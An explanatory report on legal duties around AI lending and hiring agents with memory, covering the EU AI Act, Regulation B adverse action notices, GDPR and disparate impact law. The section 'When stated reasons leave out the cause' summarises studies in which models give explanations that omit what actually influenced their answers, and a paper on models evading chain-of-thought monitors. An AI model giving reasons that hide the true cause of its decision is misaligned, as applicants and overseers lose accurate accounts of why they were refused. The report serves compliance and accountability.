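### Which credit and hiring agents are high-risk in the EU?

The EU AI Act's strictest rules on changes apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that qualify. In employment, these include filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotions or dismissals, and monitoring workers' performance. In lending, they include evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, not companies.

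A screening agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, as is an agent that evaluates people for personal loans. An agent that assesses the noodle bar's owner as a sole trader would probably be high-risk too, but probably not if the bar is a limited company and the agent assesses only its accounts. The payroll agent isn't on the list, although the resilience act would apply to it at an EU bank.

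Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exception to the high-risk classification for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. Few loan or screening agents will qualify, since the exception excludes systems that profile individuals. Having an underwriter review each recommendation doesn't exempt an agent either. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the European Commission's guidelines confirm that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

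These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. It also exempts high-risk systems already in use by then unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

The exemption could matter a great deal for agents with memory. A private lender could introduce an agent in November 2027 and argue that its design never changes, however many lessons it stores. A recital in the original act weakens that argument because it treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", a term that also covers changes affecting compliance. But the 2026 text repeatedly refers to design, and a lender could plausibly argue that a new lesson isn't part of the design.

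### Is a lesson a substantial modification?

For systems the act does cover, the central question is whether a memory entry is a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, sets out the test in Article 3(23). A change meets it only if the provider didn't foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

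CERRE discusses a retailer that uses a settings page to lower the cutoff for its shortlist of job candidates. CERRE notes that this may change the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same. The paper leaves open whether the change is a substantial modification and asks the Commission for guidance, which was still in preparation in June 2026. A memory entry that moves the cutoff by the same amount should be classified the same way as the settings change.

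Under Article 43(4), if a high-risk system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation aren't substantial modifications. A provider will probably argue that it foresaw the change because it sold the agent as one that learns, but a statement that "the agent may learn from feedback" determines almost nothing in advance. CERRE likewise concludes that learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It also points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment, so they may be tempted to write vague descriptions.

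An agent with memory should count as a system that "continues to learn" even if its weights are fixed. The act applies to AI systems as a whole, and one of its recitals describes adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. Article 15(4) also fits memory well because it requires providers of learning systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the inputs to later decisions. The agent created this risk when it declined the noodle bar and stored the underwriter's agreement, which it could then use as evidence against the next restaurant.

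Small entries can also add up to a substantial change over, say, 200 days, which a firm might miss if it only compares each day's memory with the previous day's. Because the legal test measures change since the initial assessment, the firm should compare the agent's current behaviour with its behaviour at that assessment. If the agent's memory was empty then, all 200 days of learning count towards the change.

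A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Providers of credit and hiring systems generally carry out this assessment themselves, which makes the requirement less drastic. CERRE also cites EU product guidance under which companies needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. A provider might therefore retest only the agent's treatment of young restaurants, though it would first have to discover that the note affected them.

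### Who made the change?

The act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own agent on a general-purpose model to assess personal loans is the provider from the start. Data Protection Report gives a similar example of a company that creates an agent to sift CVs. If an employer buys a finished screening product, the vendor is the provider, but the employer takes over that role under Article 25 if it makes a substantial modification.

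When a change comes from an agent's memory, it is hard to say who made it. Suppose a recruiter rejects several candidates, the vendor's software turns those decisions into a lesson, and the agent applies it to everyone else. The recruiter didn't intend to create a rule, and the vendor never saw the candidates. CERRE sees a related problem with agents that drift into a high-risk purpose through their own behaviour, and considers Article 25 poorly suited to them. For example, an agent that an employer bought to schedule interviews might learn to offer the best slots to certain candidates and gradually become a selection tool.

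Vendors and customers would benefit from settling this in their contracts before the duties start. Under the 2026 amendments, when a customer becomes the provider, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give enough technical access for testing. For a screening agent, that access would be of little use unless it included the agent's memory and a way to test the memory's effects.

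The logs that the act requires may provide some of the evidence of who changed what. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify a possible substantial modification. A system that logs only each applicant and the outcome would probably not meet this requirement if its memory can change how it decides. Under Article 26, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and banks must keep them with the records that financial services law requires. Six months may be too short to trace a rule that an agent learned the previous year.

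### Approving what a system may learn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for approving this kind of change in advance. Under a law passed in 2022, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can later make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

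Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a maker should describe its planned modifications, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that detects pneumonia on X-rays might plan to retrain it for new scanners. The maker would state which images it will use and how accurate the new version must be, and consider whether the software might become worse at diagnosing children. A version that fails the tests doesn't go to hospitals. If the maker wants the software to detect tumours as well, it has to apply again.

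The guidance allows for changes that a device makes automatically, as well as manual updates, and for changes that differ from one hospital to another. An agent that learns from the staff of a particular bank changes in similar ways.

A bank could write a similar plan for its payroll agent. The agent could propose closing certain types of alerts, but adopt a proposal only if a test on the past year's cases showed that fewer than 0.5% of the alerts it would close had turned out to be suspicious. The note about all payroll firms would fail at 3%, while a version limited to firms that had been customers for at least a year would pass at 0.4%. A plan this specific would give an EU provider a much stronger claim to have determined changes in advance than a general statement that the agent learns.

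Medical devices are an easier case in some respects. Doctors can often confirm later whether a patient had pneumonia, whereas a lender rarely finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Device makers can also describe most planned changes precisely. An agent may write a lesson that nobody anticipated, so a plan for memory would have to limit the types of decision that memory can affect rather than list every possible lesson.

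Even a change that stays within an approved plan can make other systems less reliable. In a hypothetical example from CERRE, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and others to advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications afterwards. An update covered by a change plan makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. But the later systems were set up for the old scores, and the one that watches for complications may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. A bank would face the same problem if its agent learned to rate industries more accurately but the scorecard that uses those ratings was still set up for the old ones.

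## Can a firm give the true reason when a memory caused a refusal?

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused. The reasons help people recognise discrimination, correct mistakes and improve their chances next time. An agent with memory can make the duty to give reasons harder to meet, because a model can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its decision.

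### What a lender must tell the applicant

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B, which covers both business and personal loans. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives specific reasons or explains the applicant's right to ask for them within 60 days. For a business with revenue of $1 million or less, such as the noodle bar, the lender may give the refusal orally and explain the right to reasons when the owner applies. Larger businesses get written reasons only if they ask in writing.

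The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. It isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed to meet the lender's "internal standards or policies" or didn't reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored". Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

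The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the notice can simply give "length of residence" as the reason. The lender doesn't have to show that the factor makes sense either. If a scoring system deducted points for an old car, the notice must give "age of automobile" as a reason, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reports on a CFPB circular that applied these rules to algorithms, telling lenders not to use complex ones if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), a second circular said that ticking a reason on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms satisfies the duty only if that reason is specific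 and is a principal reason for the refusal. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

The withdrawal left the duty in place. Regulation B has no exemption for complex systems, and its commentary still requires lenders to state the factors they actually considered. A lender that couldn't explain its agent's refusals would have trouble finding a defence in that text. The consumer-law group NCLC (2025) has published advice on how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

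A bank's agent can refuse someone without the bank realising that it owes them a notice. Suppose the noodle bar's owner asks the bank's chat agent about a loan and gives the bar's age and income. If the agent evaluates those details, retrieves the restaurant note and replies that the bank wouldn't lend, it has probably denied an application. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, whether an inquiry becomes an application depends on how the lender responds, not on what the customer asks. A general description of the bank's lending rules wouldn't turn the inquiry into an application.

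Applicants can be turned away without getting a reason for refusal when an agent's memory adds a paperwork requirement. An agent that has learned to ask seasonal workers for two years of tax returns could send a notice of incompleteness, which names the missing documents and sets a deadline. If the applicant doesn't reply in time, the lender has no further duty to notify them. The applicant doesn't learn that the requirement came from an agent's note.

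### A notice for the noodle bar

The noodle bar's income is 1.4 times its debt payments, above the bank's minimum of 1.25, but the agent recommended declining the application because of the restaurant note. The bank now asks the agent to draft the adverse action notice.

A model that has to justify a refusal can usually find something in the file to support one. In this example, the agent would recommend approving 95% of files like the bar's if it didn't have the note, so "income insufficient for existing debts" is a false reason for the refusal. A busy underwriter might well sign it anyway, because the bar spends $5,000 of its $7,000 monthly income on debt, which makes the reason sound sensible.

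| Reason in the notice | Would it be lawful? |
|---|---|
| "Did not meet our lending standards" | No. It names no factor. |
| "Income insufficient for existing debts" | No. The debt ratio didn't decide the case. |
| "Application incomplete" | No. The bank had enough information to decide. |
| "Length of time in business" | Doubtful. The agent would probably have approved a florist of the same age. |
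| "Restaurant open for less than two years" | Yes. It gives both facts that decided the case. |

"Length of time in business" is the easiest of the faulty reasons to defend. The regulation's sample letter for business loans suggests a similar one, "lack of established earnings record". CustomsMobile's copy of the forms includes the rule that proper use of this letter satisfies the duty, but a lender can't use it properly if the reason it inserts is inaccurate. The owner also wouldn't learn that the bank treats restaurants differently, which she might need to know to suspect discrimination, for instance if immigrants own most of the new restaurants in town.

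When a lender relies on judgment, the commentary requires reasons based on what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed in the applicant's record. If the underwriter who agreed with the agent considered the bar's age and type of business herself, those are her reasons too. If she approved the recommendation without opening the file, the bank has to find out what influenced the agent.

The commentary's rule for combined systems supports the same conclusion. If an applicant passes a scoring stage and then fails a judgmental one, the reasons given must come from the judgmental stage. The noodle bar passed the ratio test and failed the agent's assessment, so by analogy the bank can't give the ratio as its reason.

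The last notice in the table is lawful even though the rule behind it is foolish. The bank doesn't have to mention the note or the unrelated paperwork errors that led to it, so the owner gets a true reason for the refusal but has no way to discover that it is a bad one.

If the bank also relied on a credit report about the owner, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a further disclosure naming the company that supplied the report, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. The bank can combine this disclosure with the Regulation B notice, but neither replaces the other. For example, saying that a credit report contributed to the refusal isn't enough if the real reason was a missed payment recorded in it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025) adds that every consumer refused on the basis of a report must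 receive this disclosure, whereas Regulation B lets a lender notify just one of several joint applicants.

The agent's note wouldn't trigger the credit-report disclosure, because it came from the bank's own files. The disclosure might apply if a vendor collected what its agents had learned about named borrowers at one bank and supplied it to others. The vendor could then count as a credit reporting company, which has much heavier duties. Supplying a general lesson about restaurants probably wouldn't make it one, because the lesson isn't about any particular borrower.

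### Scoring systems and judgmental systems

Regulation B divides methods of assessing applicants into two kinds. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system, which must meet four conditions:

1. Its data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
2. Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests.
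3. The developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions get worse.

Every other method is a judgmental system, even if a computer runs it.

An agent steered by learned rules almost certainly counts as judgmental. Three returned files aren't a sample of good and bad borrowers, and nobody validated the restaurant note. Seeing thousands of cases wouldn't automatically take an agent out of that category. The bank would also need repayment records and a statistical test of how well the agent predicted repayment, and it would have to repeat the test as the memory changed.

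A bank may combine a sound scorecard with an agent that uses judgment without the scorecard losing its status. It is less clear whether the scorecard keeps that status if the agent supplies one of its inputs, such as the industry risk rating, because a scorecard validated on human analysts' ratings may predict less well with an agent's. The CFPB expects lenders to review a scorecard's performance periodically and suggests, as one method, checking whether recent applicants still resemble the population used for validation.

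The division most clearly affects how a lender may use a person's age. These age rules don't apply to the noodle bar's sixteen months in business. CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a sound scoring system to use age as a variable, provided that it doesn't penalise people aged 62 or over. If the most favoured younger group gets 20 points for age, a 65-year-old must get at least 20.

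A lender using a judgmental system may consider age only case by case, as part of assessing something else about the applicant's creditworthiness. It could ask whether a 60-year-old's retirement income would cover the last years of a loan, but it couldn't refuse her because she is 60. A learned rule such as "applicants over 60: recommend a shorter loan" would be unlawful under almost any reading, because it applies to a whole group regardless of individual circumstances.

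Some other plausible lessons are unlawful in both kinds of system. After several borrowers with part-time jobs miss payments, an agent might write "count part-time income at half". Regulation B forbids lenders from automatically discounting income because it comes from part-time work. They must assess how reliable it is from the applicant's actual circumstances, not from statistics about a group. A reviewer who didn't know the rule could mistake such a note for ordinary prudence. By contrast, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that in July the CFPB removed its test for discriminatory effects, which covered neutral rules that happen to affect some groups more than others.

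### Keeping what the agent read

To give the right reason, or to defend it later, a bank has to know what information the agent had. CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders to keep the application, the notice, the stated reasons and "any other written or recorded information used in evaluating the application". They must generally keep these for 25 months after notifying a personal borrower and 12 months after notifying a business. For businesses with revenue above $1 million, the minimum is 60 days, or 12 months if the business asks for the reasons or asks the lender to keep the records.

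A memory entry that the model read while assessing an application closely fits the phrase "recorded information used". An exception for computerized decisions lets a lender keep only the items it entered from the application form, provided the system decides mechanically from those items alone. An agent with memory does not meet that condition because it also uses its notes, so the same form could get a different answer next month.

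The easiest solution is to copy every retrieved entry into the loan file at the time of the decision. The bank needs access for a year to the wording of the note that affected the noodle bar, and a vendor's version history may not go back that far.

### When stated reasons leave out the cause

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a bank could use that text to draft the notice. But the text can omit something that changed the answer. The model generates it like any other output, so it isn't a record of the computation that produced the decision.

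Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave two early models a few solved multiple-choice questions, with the options rearranged so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions where it was wrong. Suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt had a larger effect, cutting accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. In both tests, the explanations almost never mentioned the influence and instead argued for the wrong answer on other grounds. An agent that retrieves records of four declined restaurants before assessing a fifth is in a similar position to the models that had seen only A as the right answer.

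Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic later tested models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they inserted several kinds of hint into exam questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest.

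The restaurant note causes about 16 extra refusals a month at the bank. If the lower figure applied there, only four of those applicants would get the true reason. A real loan agent might do considerably better, because it is meant to use its memory entries and so has less reason to leave them out than a hint that can look like cheating on an exam. The bank can also instruct the agent to discuss each entry, as Ouyang and colleagues do. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

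Results from other tests are more favourable. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't have reached both answers by sound reasoning. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this way on 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04% when it reasoned first. The same model had left out three-quarters of the hints that changed its answers. Its reasoning could evidently be consistent and still omit an outside influence, and for memory that omission matters more than inconsistency.

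Models also seem to reveal more when they have to work through a hard problem in writing. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that difficult tasks make it much harder for a model to hide what it is doing. Unfortunately, following the restaurant note takes hardly any reasoning, because the model only has to match the business to a short instruction.

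*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests models on hiring, which is closer to a real business decision. When the task included realistic details about the employer, interview rates for equally qualified candidates differed by up to 12% according to race or sex. The models' written reasoning discussed experience and skills and gave no sign of this bias, even when the models inferred a candidate's background from indirect clues such as a college.

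### What a retrieval log can prove

A log of retrieved entries is worth keeping because the bank can use it to establish for certain what the model received, without relying on the model's own explanation. The software records each entry it inserts into the context window. If the restaurant note isn't in the log for the noodle bar's application, it can't have influenced that decision directly.

A log can't establish that an entry caused the refusal. Suppose p₁ is the chance that the agent declines a certain kind of file with the entry, and p₀ the chance without it. If the entry never turns a decline into an approval, its share of the refusals is:

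(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The agent declines 90% of files like the noodle bar's when it has the note and 5% when it doesn't. About 85 of every 90 refusals with the note, or 94%, therefore wouldn't have happened without it. A different note, about slow-paying customers, might raise the chance of a decline from 60% to 65%. That note would account for only five of every 65 refusals, or 8%. The log would look the same in both cases, showing that the software retrieved the note and the agent declined.

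The bank therefore has to rerun the case without the entry, and do so several times because the model's answers vary. This test can still mislead if two entries have the same effect. If the memory also contains "new food businesses: recommend decline", a reviewer who removed one entry at a time would see no change and wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

The notice must also name facts about the applicant rather than the memory entry. Staff can look for these facts by changing one detail of the application at a time and rerunning the agent. They could change the noodle bar to a florist, then change it back to a restaurant and make the business three years old. If the agent recommends approval in both cases, the type of business and its age both belong in the notice. Running each version fifty times would take little staff time, but the bank would have to do this before sending the notice,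 within the 30-day limit.

### Explanations in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data about people, so it would protect the noodle bar's owner if she traded under her own name, but it wouldn't generally cover data about a limited company. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A lender may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the lender must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

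Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. This goes further than Regulation B, which requires a firm to name the factor but not to explain how it affected the decision.

A bank may still be subject to Article 22 if its underwriter agrees with every recommendation the agent makes. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had supplied a score to a bank, which then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Although that case involved two companies, the reasoning would probably extend to an agent and an underwriter at the same bank. The ruling doesn't settle how often the underwriter would have to disagree for her review to count.

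In its February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court explained what information people can demand. An Austrian woman had been refused a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

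The bank could give the noodle bar's owner that kind of explanation: "We would have recommended approval if your restaurant had been open for two years." It can produce this from the tests with altered applications. Leaving out the learned rule would be much harder to justify, since that is the principle the agent applied. A description of the bank's written credit policy would be accurate but wouldn't explain why she was refused.

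If the memory consists of raw cases, explaining the decision could also reveal other applicants' finances. In a similar conflict over trade secrets and other people's data, the court ruled that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Both rulings concern the wording of Article 22 that the European Commission proposed changing in November 2025.

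Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to ask the firm that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't have to be solely automated, so the right still applies if an underwriter carefully reviewed the case. The right covers personal loans and hiring, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

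When people can start using the right to an explanation is debatable. The article is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties for high-risk systems, but it depends on that chapter's rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. A firm would be sensible to have explanations ready before December 2027.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy rules give people a new right to information about automated decision-making technology used in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They can ask for a plain-language explanation of the system's purpose, the logic it applied to their data and how the business used the output, though the business can withhold trade secrets. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

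The right applies only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It doesn't apply if an underwriter understands the agent's output, reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The state's privacy law also exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes most data about personal loans. That law doesn't cover business loans in the same way, so the noodle bar's owner might have a better claim than someone refused a car loan. Job applicants can use the right too.

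Colorado will require more of banks starting on the same date. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), they must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct inaccuracies. If "all the data" includes memory entries, the owner could see the restaurant note. The right to correct it might still not help her. An applicant can prove that the bank recorded the wrong income, but she can't prove "recommend decline" wrong, because it isn't a fact about her. A bank could also argue that the duty covers only information about the customer, which would exclude the note because it doesn't mention her.

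### Is a note easier to explain than a score?

A supporter of agents could argue that memory is less of a problem than this suggests. Anyone can read the restaurant note, whereas a modern scoring model may combine hundreds of variables in ways that even its developers can't describe in words. A lender that wants to send honest notices might reasonably prefer the agent.

The comparison looks different for a traditional scorecard, because its points determine the result by simple addition. The commentary accepts a method of choosing reasons that compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose the noodle bar went through such a scorecard and failed:

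| Factor | Noodle bar | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in business | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Type of business | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| Debt ratio | 40 | 38 | None |

The notice would list time in business first and type of business second. The owner may find the points puzzling, but anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same reasons. The rule in the agent's memory is easier to understand, but the bank has to run experiments to find out whether the agent used it.

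Complex machine-learning scores are a fairer comparison. Lenders estimate each variable's contribution to a score, and different methods can rank the reasons differently. With a single clear note, logged and tested, a lender could well give an applicant a more accurate reason than one of those estimates would provide. This advantage shrinks as the memory grows. An agent may read fifteen entries about one application, some favoring approval and others refusal, and nobody can find the principal reason by reading them.

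The argument fails for memory that contains only raw cases. The bank might know that the agent retrieved four declined restaurant applications and that removing them changes the result, but "your application resembled others we declined" gives no factor from the applicant's own record. If tests with altered applications don't reveal one, the bank shouldn't guess. It can have an underwriter who hasn't seen the agent's recommendation decide the case and, if she also refuses, send the applicant her reasons.

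## What do hiring laws require of a screening agent that keeps learning?

Under US employment law, a rule can be unlawful because of whom it excludes, even if the employer gives an accurate reason for each refusal. Courts have applied this law to employers' unwritten practices for decades. Employment law therefore suits learned rules better than bank model guidance does, though one of the newer laws on hiring software allows a tool to go a year between checks.

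Suppose an insurer uses an agent to screen 1,000 applicants a month for call-centre jobs. The agent recommends whom to interview, and recruiters usually agree. In February they reject four of its recommendations because two people wanted part-time work, one lived too far away and one had just taken another job. All four had also been out of work for more than a year, so the agent writes the note "more than a year since last job: do not interview". The note excludes many people who have been raising children or recovering from an illness.

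### When a habit counts as a practice

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban also covers neutral requirements that exclude one group more than another and have no connection to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991. An applicant must show that a particular practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the applicant can win by identifying an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

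Clara Watson, a Black employee of a Texas bank, applied for four promotions, and each went to a white colleague. The bank had no precise criteria for promotion and relied on supervisors' judgement. The supervisors who turned her down were all white. In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust (1988), the Court held that employees can challenge such discretionary decisions on the basis of their effects. Otherwise, an employer could avoid the law by replacing a written test with its supervisors' opinions.

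After Watson, the insurer can't defend the agent's note by saying that nobody adopted it as policy. If the agent uses the note to screen applicants, the note is part of how the insurer selects them. Approval might still matter as evidence, because a manager who had reviewed the note might be able to explain why the job required recent work experience.

An applicant could have more trouble identifying the practice. The 1991 law lets her challenge a whole decision process if she can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. That exception fits a supervisor's hunches, but staff can rerun an agent's cases without a particular note, so a court might expect her to identify the note she is challenging. To do that, she would have to get the agent's memory from the insurer or its vendor during the lawsuit.

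### One memory for every applicant

In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), the plaintiffs sued on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former female employees. Wal-Mart left most decisions on pay and promotion to local managers. The Supreme Court accepted that such discretion could be unlawful under Watson, but refused to let the women sue as a class because they hadn't shown that thousands of managers used their discretion in "a common mode". Each manager might have had different reasons for the decisions he or she made.

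An agent's memory could supply the missing common practice. If all the insurer's recruiters use agents that share the note about time out of work, applicants in Ohio and Texas face the same rule. In Dukes, the Court's example of a common practice was a biased test that an employer gives to every applicant, and a shared note works much like such a test. The comparison is weaker if each office's agent has its own memory, since the agents may have learned different rules.

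Someone who applied in January, before the agent wrote the note, has no complaint about the note. If the insurer kept dated copies of the memory, a court could define the class as everyone the agent screened while the note was in use. Without those copies, the insurer could argue that the applicants had faced many different systems.

Courts haven't decided a case about agent memory, but a lawsuit against Workday raises similar questions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says employers using Workday's recruiting software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let other people aged 40 and over join his age discrimination claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants as one unified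 policy, even though employers may give its recommendations different weight.

One allegation in the case closely resembles a learned rule. Mobley claims that a Workday tool can detect that an employer disfavours certain candidates from a protected group, then recommend fewer of them. Workday says the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features. It also argued that any effect would depend on each employer's existing workforce. Lin replied that differences between employers didn't prevent a group claim at that stage, when plaintiffs need little more than plausible allegations.

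Lin also wrote in the order that if an employer chose all the criteria and Workday's software only applied them, Workday would be no more responsible than a spreadsheet. A learned rule would be hard to fit into that exception, because the insurer's recruiters rejected four people for unrelated reasons and never chose time out of work as a criterion.

According to HR Dive, Lin ruled in March 2026 that job applicants can bring age discrimination claims based on effects, although Workday cited two federal appeals courts that had held otherwise. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she ruled in June that claims under California law and federal disability law could proceed. The disability claim concerns "proxy indicators" of illness, including gaps in employment history, which the insurer's agent learned to penalise. In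 July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

The plaintiffs asked in September to bring the case as a class action (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that two companies built the three challenged features, trained them on different data and left each customer to configure them (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that the software discriminates, and Workday says the software looks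 only at qualifications.

### The impact ratio and the 1978 guidelines

To measure a practice's effect, employers and regulators often use the impact ratio. They calculate the share of each group that the employer selects, then divide it by the share for the most selected group:

impact ratio of group g = (selected in g ÷ applicants in g) ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose half of the insurer's 1,000 monthly applicants are men and half are women. Before the note, the agent recommends 200 men and 190 women, or 40% and 38%. The women's impact ratio is 0.95. With the note, the agent drops 10% of the men and 30% of the women it would have recommended, leaving 180 men and 133 women. The ratio falls to 0.74.

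The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, treat a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a general sign of adverse impact. This rule of thumb can flag a difference that is due to chance or miss one that is real. If an employer interviews four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75, but interviewing one more woman would make the rates equal. With 500 applicants in each group, a gap as large as the one after the note would occur by chance only about once in 700 months. At a large enough employer, even a ratio of 0.9 can be strong evidence of a real difference.

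The guidelines' definition of a selection procedure is easily broad enough to include a memory entry, since it covers informal interviews and unscored application forms as well as written tests. If a procedure has an adverse impact, the employer should generally change it or validate it by showing that it is properly related to the job. The employer could compare applicants' results with their later job performance, or show that a test samples the work itself. The insurer has four rejected applicants and no evidence that people with recent jobs answer calls better.

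Under the guidelines, employers should also keep records of the effects of their selection procedures, and those with more than 100 employees should check the figures for each job every year. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the Supreme Court held that fair overall results didn't excuse a discriminatory test that had eliminated people earlier in the process. The insurer therefore couldn't justify the note by recommending extra women who had recent jobs.

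The Uniform Guidelines may be withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, sent the White House a proposal in October 2026 to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, very likely the Uniform Guidelines. Withdrawal would remove the best-known federal guide to validation but leave the statutory ban on unjustified effects in place.

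### What remains after the federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against discriminatory effects, known as disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the EEOC had earlier supported Mobley's case. By that autumn the EEOC was closing pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact.

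In July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the workforce reports that large employers have filed since 1966, which the agency has used to guide some investigations (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). In October, it rescinded guidance on screening people with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). That guidance warned employers about blanket exclusions, and an agent could easily learn such an exclusion from a few rejections.

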